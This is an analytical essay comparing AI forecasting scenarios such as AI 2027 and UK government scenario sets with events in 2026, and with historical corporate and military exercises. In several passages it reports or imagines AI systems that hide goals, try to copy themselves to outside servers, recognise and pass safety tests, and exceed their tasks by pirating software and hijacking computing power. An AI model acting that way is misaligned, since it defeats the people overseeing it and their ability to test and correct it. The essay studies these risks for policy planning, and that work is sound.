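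The November change came from new evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on 11 weeks of access to internal company data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

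All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of that year.

But METR's estimate could be well off. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models reduces it to 1.4. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration. He had previously used a figure of seven for how much faster AI made each researcher. He then worked out that a company with that speed-up should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

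He prefers a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the best AI. By his calculation, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. But the alternative in that survey was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI, so 1.3 is probably too low for the total effect. He makes a stronger point about what comes next. METR measured progress in AI research, and AI that automates this research could still need slow, real-world data to get better at law or medicine. That would delay the end of the story more than the part inside the company.

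### Secrecy in the story and in 2026

At the start of 2026, the secrecy in the story looked exaggerated. The authors had expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind, but they estimated that the leading American companies were actually at most two months apart. Such close competition gives a company a strong reason to sell the models it has. A reader of the February grading commented that customers seemed to get the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff.

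By the end of the year, the story looked more realistic. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also described a debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees wanted to stop training new models.

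OpenBrain, however, keeps its models back largely to win a race, while the employees Mills spoke to think the real models are too dangerous to release. The consequences could still be similar, since a company that can't safely sell a model can go on using it for research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had never been released. METR had warned about this kind of harm before release in January 2025.

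Outsiders also know more than they do in the story, where the public learns about Agent-4 from a single leak. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and then presented the proof, so the model was hardly a secret. Outsiders can't easily see the pace of research, though. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's reason for protecting its methods from competitors is legitimate, but it gets stronger as the methods improve, so outsiders may see least when research is fastest.

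The outside checks also come late. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

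### Six weeks and 14 days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30 he announced two measures that directly address internal use. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

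The 14-day wait delays each model's contribution to building the next, which is the source of the feedback in *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout an intelligence explosion, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

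Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, and waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Both descriptions could be right. The delay may use up much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, which is a good argument for making every company wait.

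In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He says his group had already written about the idea, calling it "deployment lags". If Amodei did get the idea from them, he got it from their policy papers. OpenBrain faces no such rule in the scenario, so a reader could learn from it why a delay might help, but would have to come up with the rule themselves.

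### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, explicitly covers companies' internal use of their AI models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also protects whistleblowers. But the public can't see the summaries, and the state can't use them to make a company stop using a model internally.

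Three months could also be a long time between reports. When Agent-3 arrives in the story, the multiplier is about 4, so a company reporting quarterly would make a year's worth of ordinary progress between summaries. With Agent-4, the multiplier is about 50, and the company would make more than 12 years' worth. A law written for that situation would need to require a new report whenever the pace of research changed, instead of on fixed dates.

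The European Union's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to following the act, also agree to tell regulators how a model has been used to develop or test other models. A company could still avoid much of this by never releasing its strongest model in Europe, as OpenBrain would want to do with Agent-4. Amodei's proposals would partly address this problem in the United States by requiring a risk assessment before internal use and letting the government block that use.

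Neither SB 53 nor the code credits a scenario, and both had precedents from before *AI 2027*. The first draft of the European code, from November 2024, already listed automated AI research as a systemic risk. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety assessments before a company used a powerful model, even internally, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53's backers cited the group's report as a basis for the new bill. The report drew many of its lessons from history, including the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew.

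People who worked on either text may have read *AI 2027* before they finished, but legislation is unlikely to acknowledge a story's influence. Committee papers, consultation responses or interviews with the drafters would be better places to look for it. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project published a post praising the European code as "surprisingly thoughtful". The group would have had less reason to be surprised if it had shaped the code.

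The code does require companies to write scenarios describing how each systemic risk they identify could develop, in as much detail as they consider appropriate. These will probably look more like threat models than future histories, since each one starts from a risk the company has already identified.

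## Building scenarios for governments

Governments usually start their scenarios from what they don't know, such as how capable AI will become or who will control it, while companies that follow the European code write scenarios about risks they have already identified. Government planners use a method that companies adopted much earlier. They choose a few "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. They pick two extreme but plausible outcomes for each one and combine them into possible worlds. They then discard the combinations that make no sense and write up a handful of the rest as stories, and officials test their policies in each.

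A set of worlds covers more possibilities than a single future history like *AI 2027*, and readers are less likely to fix on one outcome. But each story mostly describes the situation at its end date, so the authors can skip many of the decisions they would have to explain if they wrote forward from the present.

### Five worlds from 32 combinations

A good example is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The scenarios started from 27 uncertainties, grouped into five: how capable AI is, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

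Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team ruled out those whose outcomes could not plausibly occur together, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting. The table gives GO-Science's scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
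| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Powerful open-source agents cause accidents and help attackers |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Reliable, specialized AI replaces workers and provokes a backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Many suppliers, including authoritarian states, offer AI, and fraud spreads |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | A company launches what it calls AGI, and nobody can test it fully |
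| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Progress slows and investors lose interest |

Each story comes with questions for policymakers. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and hijack computing power to finish their tasks. GO-Science asks whether regulating a system's original developers is enough when anyone can adapt it after release. In AI "Wild West", the police may need AI of their own to cope with the volume of crime. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, people depend so heavily on one system that it is unclear how anyone could pause it.

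A minister could use the scenarios to check a proposal for compulsory safety tests before a company can release a powerful model. The tests would probably work well enough in AI Disappoints. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the models would pass and people would still lose their jobs. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, other people would modify the systems after the tests, and in AI "Wild West", some suppliers would be hostile states. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the system might pass because it recognized that it was being tested.

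The minister would learn more about the tests' weaknesses from these five stories than from most single stories. But *AI 2027* makes one weakness obvious that none of the five would reveal. A model can be dangerous before release, while the company is using it for research.

### The combination that nobody wrote up

The experts told GO-Science that very capable AI fitted best with controlled access, weak safety and little global cooperation, but none of the five scenarios combines all of these. Unpredictable Advanced AI has open access, and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scores 4 out of 5 for safety. *AI 2027* roughly describes the missing combination, in which a few companies control powerful and unsafe AI while countries compete.

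The experts paired high capability with each of the other outcomes separately, so they may not have thought it likely that all four would occur together. Still, choosing scenarios for variety can easily leave out a combination that experts expect, because it may look too similar to others on the list.

The scenarios shared evidence and experts with a paper on future risks, and weren't meant to be an independent search for risks. GO-Science had consulted over 50 experts for that paper between April and September 2023. Another paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, covered nearer dangers, such as fake media that erodes trust in government. All three documents were annexes to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, produced for the summit.

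The stories did add a few things. GO-Science's evidence chapter explains why nobody can test a very general system in every possible use, but only the story mentions that the system might recognize a test. This idea made the office's own analysis more precise, though in 2014 Bostrom had already described an AI that behaves well for strategic reasons.

The public raised a more interesting challenge in workshops commissioned by GO-Science, where 32 people discussed the scenarios. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, economic growth brings in more tax. Participants couldn't see how the economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. In the government's 2026 rewrite of this scenario, falling wages and rising unemployment canceled out almost all the expected growth, and income tax revenue fell. Economists may have influenced this change more than the workshops did, but the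 participants had noticed a real weakness in a scenario that dozens of experts had helped to write.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the UK government published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, with job losses as a sixth uncertainty. AI progress slows in two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in another two, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off.

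Take-Off fills the gap in the earlier set. It scores 5 for capability, 2 for access, and 1 for both security and cooperation. In this scenario, AI research is automated, and the leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators dismiss the concern because they are racing China. *AI 2027* had told a similar story 14 months earlier, so Take-Off is poor evidence that the government's method can find such a risk by itself.

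### A larger grid for European policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used a similar method for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios it finished in April 2025. It listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded whole groups of these combinations at a time and sorted the rest into about ten types of world.

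Discarding groups of combinations is quick, but one doubtful assumption can remove a large part of the grid. The team assumed that the US and China wouldn't start an all-out AI race until AI could automate research, which removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. But governments can also race toward something they only expect, as China does at the start of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.

Another rule removes worlds without an AI treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the US is less than a year ahead of China. These conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American, so the rule also removes a world in which China has a clear lead. The team may not have intended this. Someone writing that world as a story would probably have noticed that it was possible.

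The team also left out worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these plausible but less relevant to policy. That is reasonable for a planning tool, but it means readers can't infer how likely bad outcomes are from the number of them in the set.

These projects also share people and sources. The think tank drew on *What 2026 looks like* when choosing its factors and exchanged informal feedback with other scenario groups, including the *AI 2027* team. The UK's advisers in 2026 included Hamish Hobbs, first author of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), a paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The UK update cites that paper, and both the UK government and the think tank used the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence. If the same risk appears in several of these documents, it may have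 come from a single source.

### Coups, disempowerment and internal use

The table shows how far the two UK sets and the think tank's 25 factors cover the three concerns traced in earlier sections.

| Concern | GO-Science, 2024 | UK government, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations' factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Missing, though companies gain enormous power | Missing, though most of the ingredients are there | Missing |
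| Gradual disempowerment | Hinted at, through dependence on AI | Present, in a few lines | Missing |
| Hidden internal use | Missing | Hinted at, through delayed public access | Hinted at, since companies may not deploy AI that can automate research |

Take-Off comes close to describing a coup, but nobody in the story tries to seize power. A partnership between the US government and the leading AI companies holds extreme power, AI makes the most important decisions about buying weapons, and the leading system has secret goals. If an executive had planted those goals, they would be much like the secret loyalties in Davidson's report. The 2024 set includes a short list of unlikely shocks. In one of them, technology companies influence world events at least as effectively as countries do, but it doesn't include an attempt to seize power either.

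The 2026 set describes gradual disempowerment more directly. In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say on big decisions but override AI less and less. It predicts that people will become "increasingly disempowered" after 2030 even if AI remains secure. Income tax revenue also falls, which could give governments less reason to listen to citizens, according to Kulveit and colleagues. The story treats the lost revenue only as a budget problem, even though the Treasury took part in the workshops and the advisers included Anton Korinek, an economist whose work inspired the wage model in Kulveit's paper. The update's reference list doesn't include the paper.

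In Take-Off, the public has models about six months behind the best ones, which the US government knows about and controls access to. Take-Off suggests that after 2030 the US might stop releasing its leading systems to the public altogether. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview two months before Take-Off came out.

The method partly explains these gaps, because critical uncertainties are mostly causes, while a coup or a loss of influence is a consequence. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, dropped job losses and decisive military advantage from its main list because they depended largely on other factors, and it would probably have dropped a coup for the same reason. A grid can produce a world in which one company is far ahead, but the writer still has to ask what the people running that company would do next.

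### Evidence that a decision changed

The UK government reports that departments have used its scenarios widely to test policies. Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the 2026 set for its own planning. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, then revised its versions. The published account describes this process but doesn't name a policy that the department changed as a result.

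The department also made the test easier by assuming that AI would be highly capable. It used three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out the two in which progress slows. None of the three starts from disappointing AI, yet a health service that counts on AI to save money would be in most trouble if the savings never came.

To show that a scenario changed a decision, a department could explain what its draft policy lacked and what the scenario test led it to add, as *AI 2040* does for verification technology. Without such a record, use of the scenarios shows only that officials found them worth discussing.

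### What an official scenario can include

The UK government takes no new action in any of its own scenarios, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. GO-Science admits that this inaction is implausible. The rule also excludes some of the most serious political risks before any expert has voted, such as British ministers using AI to seize power or no longer listening to voters.

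GO-Science also had experts vote, and counted a scenario as plausible if they generally felt that it could happen. A danger that one specialist understands and the others doubt could easily fail that test. The list of unlikely shocks is a sensible remedy. The 2024 list included AI that improves itself until it surpasses all humans, and by 2026 something close to this had become one of the five main scenarios.

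Diplomacy probably affects the wording too. Take-Off refers to uncertainty about "regional security dynamics in strategically sensitive areas". According to the update's own evidence section, Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Centre for Future Generations lists a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan among its factors. An official can test a plan for new data centers against a blockade much more easily than against "regional security dynamics".

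Scenario writers also face pressure to include good news. GO-Science left out mostly favorable futures in 2024 because it wanted every story to give policymakers problems to solve. The 2026 team made balance one of its principles and added Augmented Growth, in which AI is mostly secure and the economy booms. To keep the total at five, it merged the two earlier stories about the most capable AI. A department planning for growth may well need the hopeful story, but the set now has only one story about extremely capable AI.

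A balanced range of scenarios can also go out of date at one end. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 still has trouble producing new insights. By November 2026, five months after the government published them, the Anthropic mathematician mentioned earlier had used an AI model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At least in mathematics, real AI is already stronger than the AI in two of the five scenarios for 2030. Departments that use those two as their cautious cases need new ones, though this doesn't count as a failed forecast because the government gave no odds for any of the five.

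## Learning from corporate and military scenarios

Nobody can yet check most of the warnings in the UK government's scenarios for 2030. Companies and armed forces have been writing and playing scenarios for much longer, and people often cite a few old cases to show that scenarios reveal surprises. In most of these cases, somebody had already pointed out the danger without using a scenario, and getting anyone to act was harder.

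### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Business writers often say that Royal Dutch Shell was ready because of its scenarios. Wack (1985), who led the scenario team, gives the best-known account in *Scenarios* and admits that the team's first attempt, in 1971, failed. The team had combined obvious uncertainties, such as faster or slower economic growth, and Shell's managers couldn't see how to use the result.

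The planners then considered what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but didn't have the reserves. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the income, so the planners expected producers to hold back output just as demand was rising quickly.

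In September 1972, Shell's planners showed its top managers two groups of scenarios. In one, a supply crisis came in 1975, when oil companies and producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In the other, there was enough oil. The planners called one of the optimistic scenarios "three miracles". It required explorers to find enough oil in every major region, producers to pump as much as their customers wanted, and nothing to go wrong, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's explorers estimated about a 30% chance of finding enough in each region. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time. Spelling out what business as usual required showed that it was unlikely, a method the AI Futures Project called "scenario scrutiny" about 50 years later.

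The scenarios were right about the direction of change but wrong about the date and the trigger, and they underestimated the size of the shock. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, went back through the old scenario books. He reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the official price of Saudi oil was $11.65. Jefferson says he had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12. If he remembered this correctly about 50 years later, his own estimate was more accurate than any of the scenarios.

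The main idea was also older than the scenarios. Wack himself wrote that an earlier Shell study of the year 2000 had predicted that power would shift to the sellers and that prices would jump. Scenario writing may deserve some credit for that study, since Turnbull (2022) reports in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that the study's author was imitating Herman Kahn. But Turnbull adds that other oil companies were giving governments similar warnings. In April 1973 the American diplomat James Akins published "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here" in *Foreign Affairs*. Shell's scenarios therefore clarified a known risk by explaining why each producer would hold back production.

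### Did Shell act on them?

Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centers were acting on the 1972 scenarios. He says this came as a shock, and it led him to design the next set to make managers question and change their picture of the world. He credits that set with preparing the company for slower growth and persuading it to give local managers more freedom.

Later writers disagree about how much of this account to believe. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls the link between scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable and argues that business journalists and consultants created much of the legend afterwards. Three former Shell planners, including Jefferson, reject the claim that scenarios let the company anticipate the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. Two of the three wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's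 method "has never really been about predicting the future". Turnbull, who used Wack's papers and British government archives, thinks Fosbrook goes too far. He finds that the forecasts did influence Shell and that its staff brought the ideas into the British government.

Both could be right, because scenarios can influence a company without making it richer. The clearest example in Jefferson's history is Shell's bad investment in nuclear power. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking over from oil, and the early scenario work encouraged Shell to invest in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company with a new type of nuclear reactor. It pulled out in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. An assessment that credits the method with success in the oil shock should also count this investment against it.

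Shell's scenarios are well documented by company standards, since many of the scenario books survive. But Shell insiders organized and paid for the only public collection and wrote most of the accounts. Shell also had its own reasons for issuing warnings. Turnbull argues that it encouraged governments to save energy partly to prevent nationalization of the oil business.

### The Naval War College and the kamikazes

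Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, gave a lecture at the Naval War College in 1960. He said that students there had war-gamed a conflict with Japan so many times and in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise", except the kamikaze attacks near its end.

He was complimenting his hosts 15 years after the war, and he left things out. In 1942, Japanese torpedoes with a far longer range than American officers thought possible helped sink several cruisers. The attack on Pearl Harbor also surprised the fleet, although American carriers had staged a mock raid on the same base one Sunday morning in 1932. Evidently, an event can still come as a surprise after it has been played out in an exercise.

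The navy's war games probably helped win the war with Japan, but their effect was gradual. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, navy leaders in Washington often ignored them. The games had their influence through the students, who tried out aircraft carriers and landings on defended islands on a game board and later commanded real ones. The navy had an official plan for war with Japan, so the risk was hardly neglected, and the games mainly added practice and detail.

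The kamikaze attacks are a more useful example because the players in the games didn't anticipate them. Beginning in October 1944, Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their planes into ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office, counts 130 Allied ships hit or damaged in the Philippines campaign alone, with 20 sunk and at least 1,400 sailors killed. There had been hints of suicide tactics, but their wide use was still a surprise. The players knew about the planes, ships and explosives, but they apparently didn't imagine giving an order they would never have given their own pilots.

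### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967, American officials met at the Pentagon to play a series of secret war games about Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* documents one from April 1964, with three teams of about 15 people. In the game, the American team bombed North Vietnam, which suffered heavily but kept up its war in the South. The Americans then had to choose between a much bigger war, which might bring in China, and an embarrassing retreat.

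Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found the same lesson throughout the series of games, even though the players, rules and starting situations changed. As early as 1962, the team playing the communists said it had set out to win even if this took years, while the Americans had seemed to want only to avoid losing. Sustained bombing began in early 1965, and events followed the games quite closely.

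General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained that the April 1964 game was rigged. He was wrong about the war, but his complaint had some basis, because the umpires decided the results by judgment instead of fixed rules. Umpires who already doubted that bombing would work could easily have produced this outcome, whoever the players were.

Plenty of people already had doubts. In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was present, describes a report that experts from several agencies finished three weeks before the game. By his summary, they concluded that bombing would not make the North give up, because the North cared more about controlling the whole country than about its few factories. Intelligence officers then took part in the game, so its outcome was not independent of their analysis. The game also didn't uncover a new risk.

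A game can produce the right warning without convincing many of its participants. Two CIA officers who took part in this one thought much of it was unrealistic. In a private memo afterwards, they complained that many participants had casually assumed bombing would weaken the communists in the South, and had underestimated how strongly the American public and other countries would react.

Two of the players, CIA director John McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked his boss why they were considering air strikes when a recent game had shown that these wouldn't work. He also wrote a 67-page critique of the plan. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, dismissed the games, and Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results reached President Johnson.

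In a *Los Angeles Times* article about another of the 1964 games, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Kempster (1985) suggested that listening to the game might have averted a tragedy. Ford gives reasons to doubt that it would have been so simple. Senior officials were thinking more about America's position in the world than about Vietnam. They believed that if South Vietnam fell, most of Southeast Asia would follow. The National Security Council made this official policy in March 1964. Nearly three months later, the president asked intelligence analysts whether it was true, and they said it mostly wasn't. The games also offered no way to save South Vietnam, so accepting their warning meant accepting defeat.

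### Millennium Challenge 2002

In summer 2002 the US military held an exercise to assess a new way of fighting fast wars. It involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, according to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side, which represented a country much like Iran.

When the Americans sent an ultimatum, Van Riper attacked first. He fired missiles from land, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) puts the losses at 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. Other accounts give 19. The controllers brought the fleet back and continued the exercise.

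Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes how the exercise was run. The controllers recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they had worked out how many ships the Americans needed to continue. His forces couldn't start attacks at night, but under one version of the rules the Americans could. In the last week of July, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's units. The Americans also fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than they could have owned by the scenario's date.

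Restarting the exercise was reasonable, since no one could send 13,500 people home after the first battle. Some of the restrictions also had practical causes, such as too few staff to run a night shift and a computer that couldn't rerun the deployment plan. The organizers' mistake was to use the same event for training, demonstrating a concept and testing it. The concept had to be able to fail for the test to mean anything, and the organizers couldn't allow that in a demonstration with thousands of real troops on a schedule. Once they had chosen the outcome, the rest of the exercise was no longer evidence that the concept worked.

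The danger was already known. Iran had attacked ships with small boats in the 1980s, and in 2000 two men in a boat full of explosives had killed 17 sailors on the USS *Cole*. Van Riper's contribution was to combine several known weapons in one sudden attack and show that a fleet's defenses might not cope with all of them together.

Just Security argues that the 2026 war with Iran proved Van Riper right. Some of the parallels are good, since Iranian units kept fighting without central command, and two months into the war the government had survived and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz. But the exercise's famous surprise attack on American ships didn't happen in the war. The United States and Israel struck first and destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy before it could leave port. Perhaps American commanders had learned from the exercise to fear such an attack, although Van Riper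 told *The Guardian* that "nothing was learned". An exercise this detailed, like a long scenario, will resemble almost any later war in some respects.

### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists bring a new flu virus home from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The virus makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000. The final exercise included federal agencies, 12 states and many local health departments and hospitals.

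The department's draft report from October 2019 describes problems that became familiar a few months later. Federal agencies couldn't agree on who was in charge, states didn't know how to ask for equipment, the country couldn't make enough masks and syringes, and the response had no obvious source of money. In March 2020, while Covid-19 was spreading and hospitals were running out of masks, the government moved leadership of the response from the health department to its disaster agency.

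Officials knew about most of these weaknesses before the exercise. The government had distributed most of the masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. The exercise was more useful for showing how the problems interacted. For example, a state that doesn't know whom to ask for masks can't get them even if some are available.

The flu scenario also shaped what people prepared for. Flu already has drugs and an established way of making vaccines, so a flu pandemic gives officials less reason to ask what happens if a new test fails, as the first American Covid-19 tests did. When *The New York Times* published the draft report in March 2020, the White House replied that it had acted on the exercise by ordering improvements to flu vaccines, which addressed the disease in the scenario but did nothing about the masks.

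Officials had only about three months between the draft report and the first American Covid-19 case, which was too little time to build mask factories but enough to settle who was in charge.

### Studies with something to compare

Case studies can't show what the same people would have decided without scenarios. Vecchiato, for example, followed Shell's investments in Russia, where managers used scenarios extensively and explored opposite ideas about how the energy market would develop, but could not observe Shell making the same decisions without scenarios.

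*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice, Sheffi and Singh, 2015) reports experiments in which practicing experts judged long-term transport investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' confidence didn't change in any consistent way, although people often say that considering several futures makes experts less overconfident. The experts liked an investment more after a scenario in which it did well and less after one in which it did badly. After using several scenarios, they also tended to prefer more flexible options.

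Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, got a more favorable result in an experiment with management students. Scenario planning made the students less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved their decisions on a business case.

The preference for flexibility is encouraging, because flexible plans should cope better with surprises of any kind. But the first experiment also shows that whoever chooses which futures the experts see can push their judgment up or down, whether or not those futures are likely. Neither experiment tested whether people noticed dangers they would otherwise have missed, and neither could run for the 20 years needed to see whether the investments paid off.

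### The exercises nobody remembers

Some old exercises become famous after a war, pandemic or oil shock resembles what they described, while the rest stay in the archives. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* mentions that senior officials usually played three or four games a year. At that rate, they would have played about 18 to 24 between 1962 and 1967, not counting the games for more junior staff. Judging how well such games predict events would require scoring all of them, including any that warned of wars that never happened.

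Chance alone can produce an impressive success. Suppose that organizations run 200 exercises, and each has a 2% chance of closely resembling a later crisis by luck. On average four will, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. A journalist who finds these matches after the crisis will have a good story, but the matches won't be evidence that the method works.

Selection can also make organizations look worse at heeding warnings than they are. When an exercise leads people to fix a problem, the disaster may never happen, and the exercise is less likely to be written about. This makes ignored warnings much easier to find than heeded ones. The famous cases therefore can't show how often exercises find real dangers, or how often people act on them.

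Corporate and military scenarios can show that failing to foresee something and failing to act on it need different remedies. Players who knew more about Japan, or who were willing to suggest things that seemed monstrous, might have helped to predict the kamikazes. More games about Vietnam would have changed little, because officials had the warning and didn't want it. In such cases it is more useful to ask whether the warning reached the person making the decision, whether it arrived before they had committed themselves, and whether it included something they could do.

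### What carries over to AI

Wack's method of studying each actor's interests carries over well to AI scenarios, and *AI 2027* does much the same with companies and governments. His search for things that are already settled also carries over well. Oil fields and refineries take years to develop, which limited how quickly anyone could respond to a shortage. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so a scenario writer can often roughly estimate how much computing power will exist in two years, though it is much harder to predict what AI will be able to do with it.

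AI planners could also copy Shell's use of "phantom" scenarios. Its 1973 set included two, in which the crisis came five or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too early. If AI develops slowly, a government that pays for verification technology loses only the money, but one that stops training radiologists because it expects AI to replace them could be short of doctors for a decade.

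The Naval War College's advantages are harder to reproduce. It had about 20 years between the wars, a known opponent, and students who would later command the fleet. An AI game can be out of date within months, and the officials who play it may have changed jobs before they need what they learned. It still makes sense to invite people who are likely to make the real decisions, as the AI Futures Project does with AI researchers and congressional staff. Crimson Contagion suggests also inviting the people who would carry out those decisions, such as data center staff, who would need to know whose orders to follow in a shutdown.

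Van Riper could play an enemy general convincingly because he was a general, but no player has comparable experience of being a superintelligence. Designers can still partly correct the mistake about the kamikazes. Human players naturally try to keep their own character alive, so designers can tell them in their instructions that an AI system with thousands of copies might sacrifice most of them without hesitation.

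Millennium Challenge is a warning for AI companies that test their own emergency plans. Suppose a company rehearses its response to an escaped model, and the player controlling the model wins in ten minutes. Because staff are booked for the whole day, the company will want to restart under easier rules, and it will probably learn something from the second round. It should record the first result before changing the rules, and report both results to its board and regulators.

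## Correcting for the pull of a detailed story

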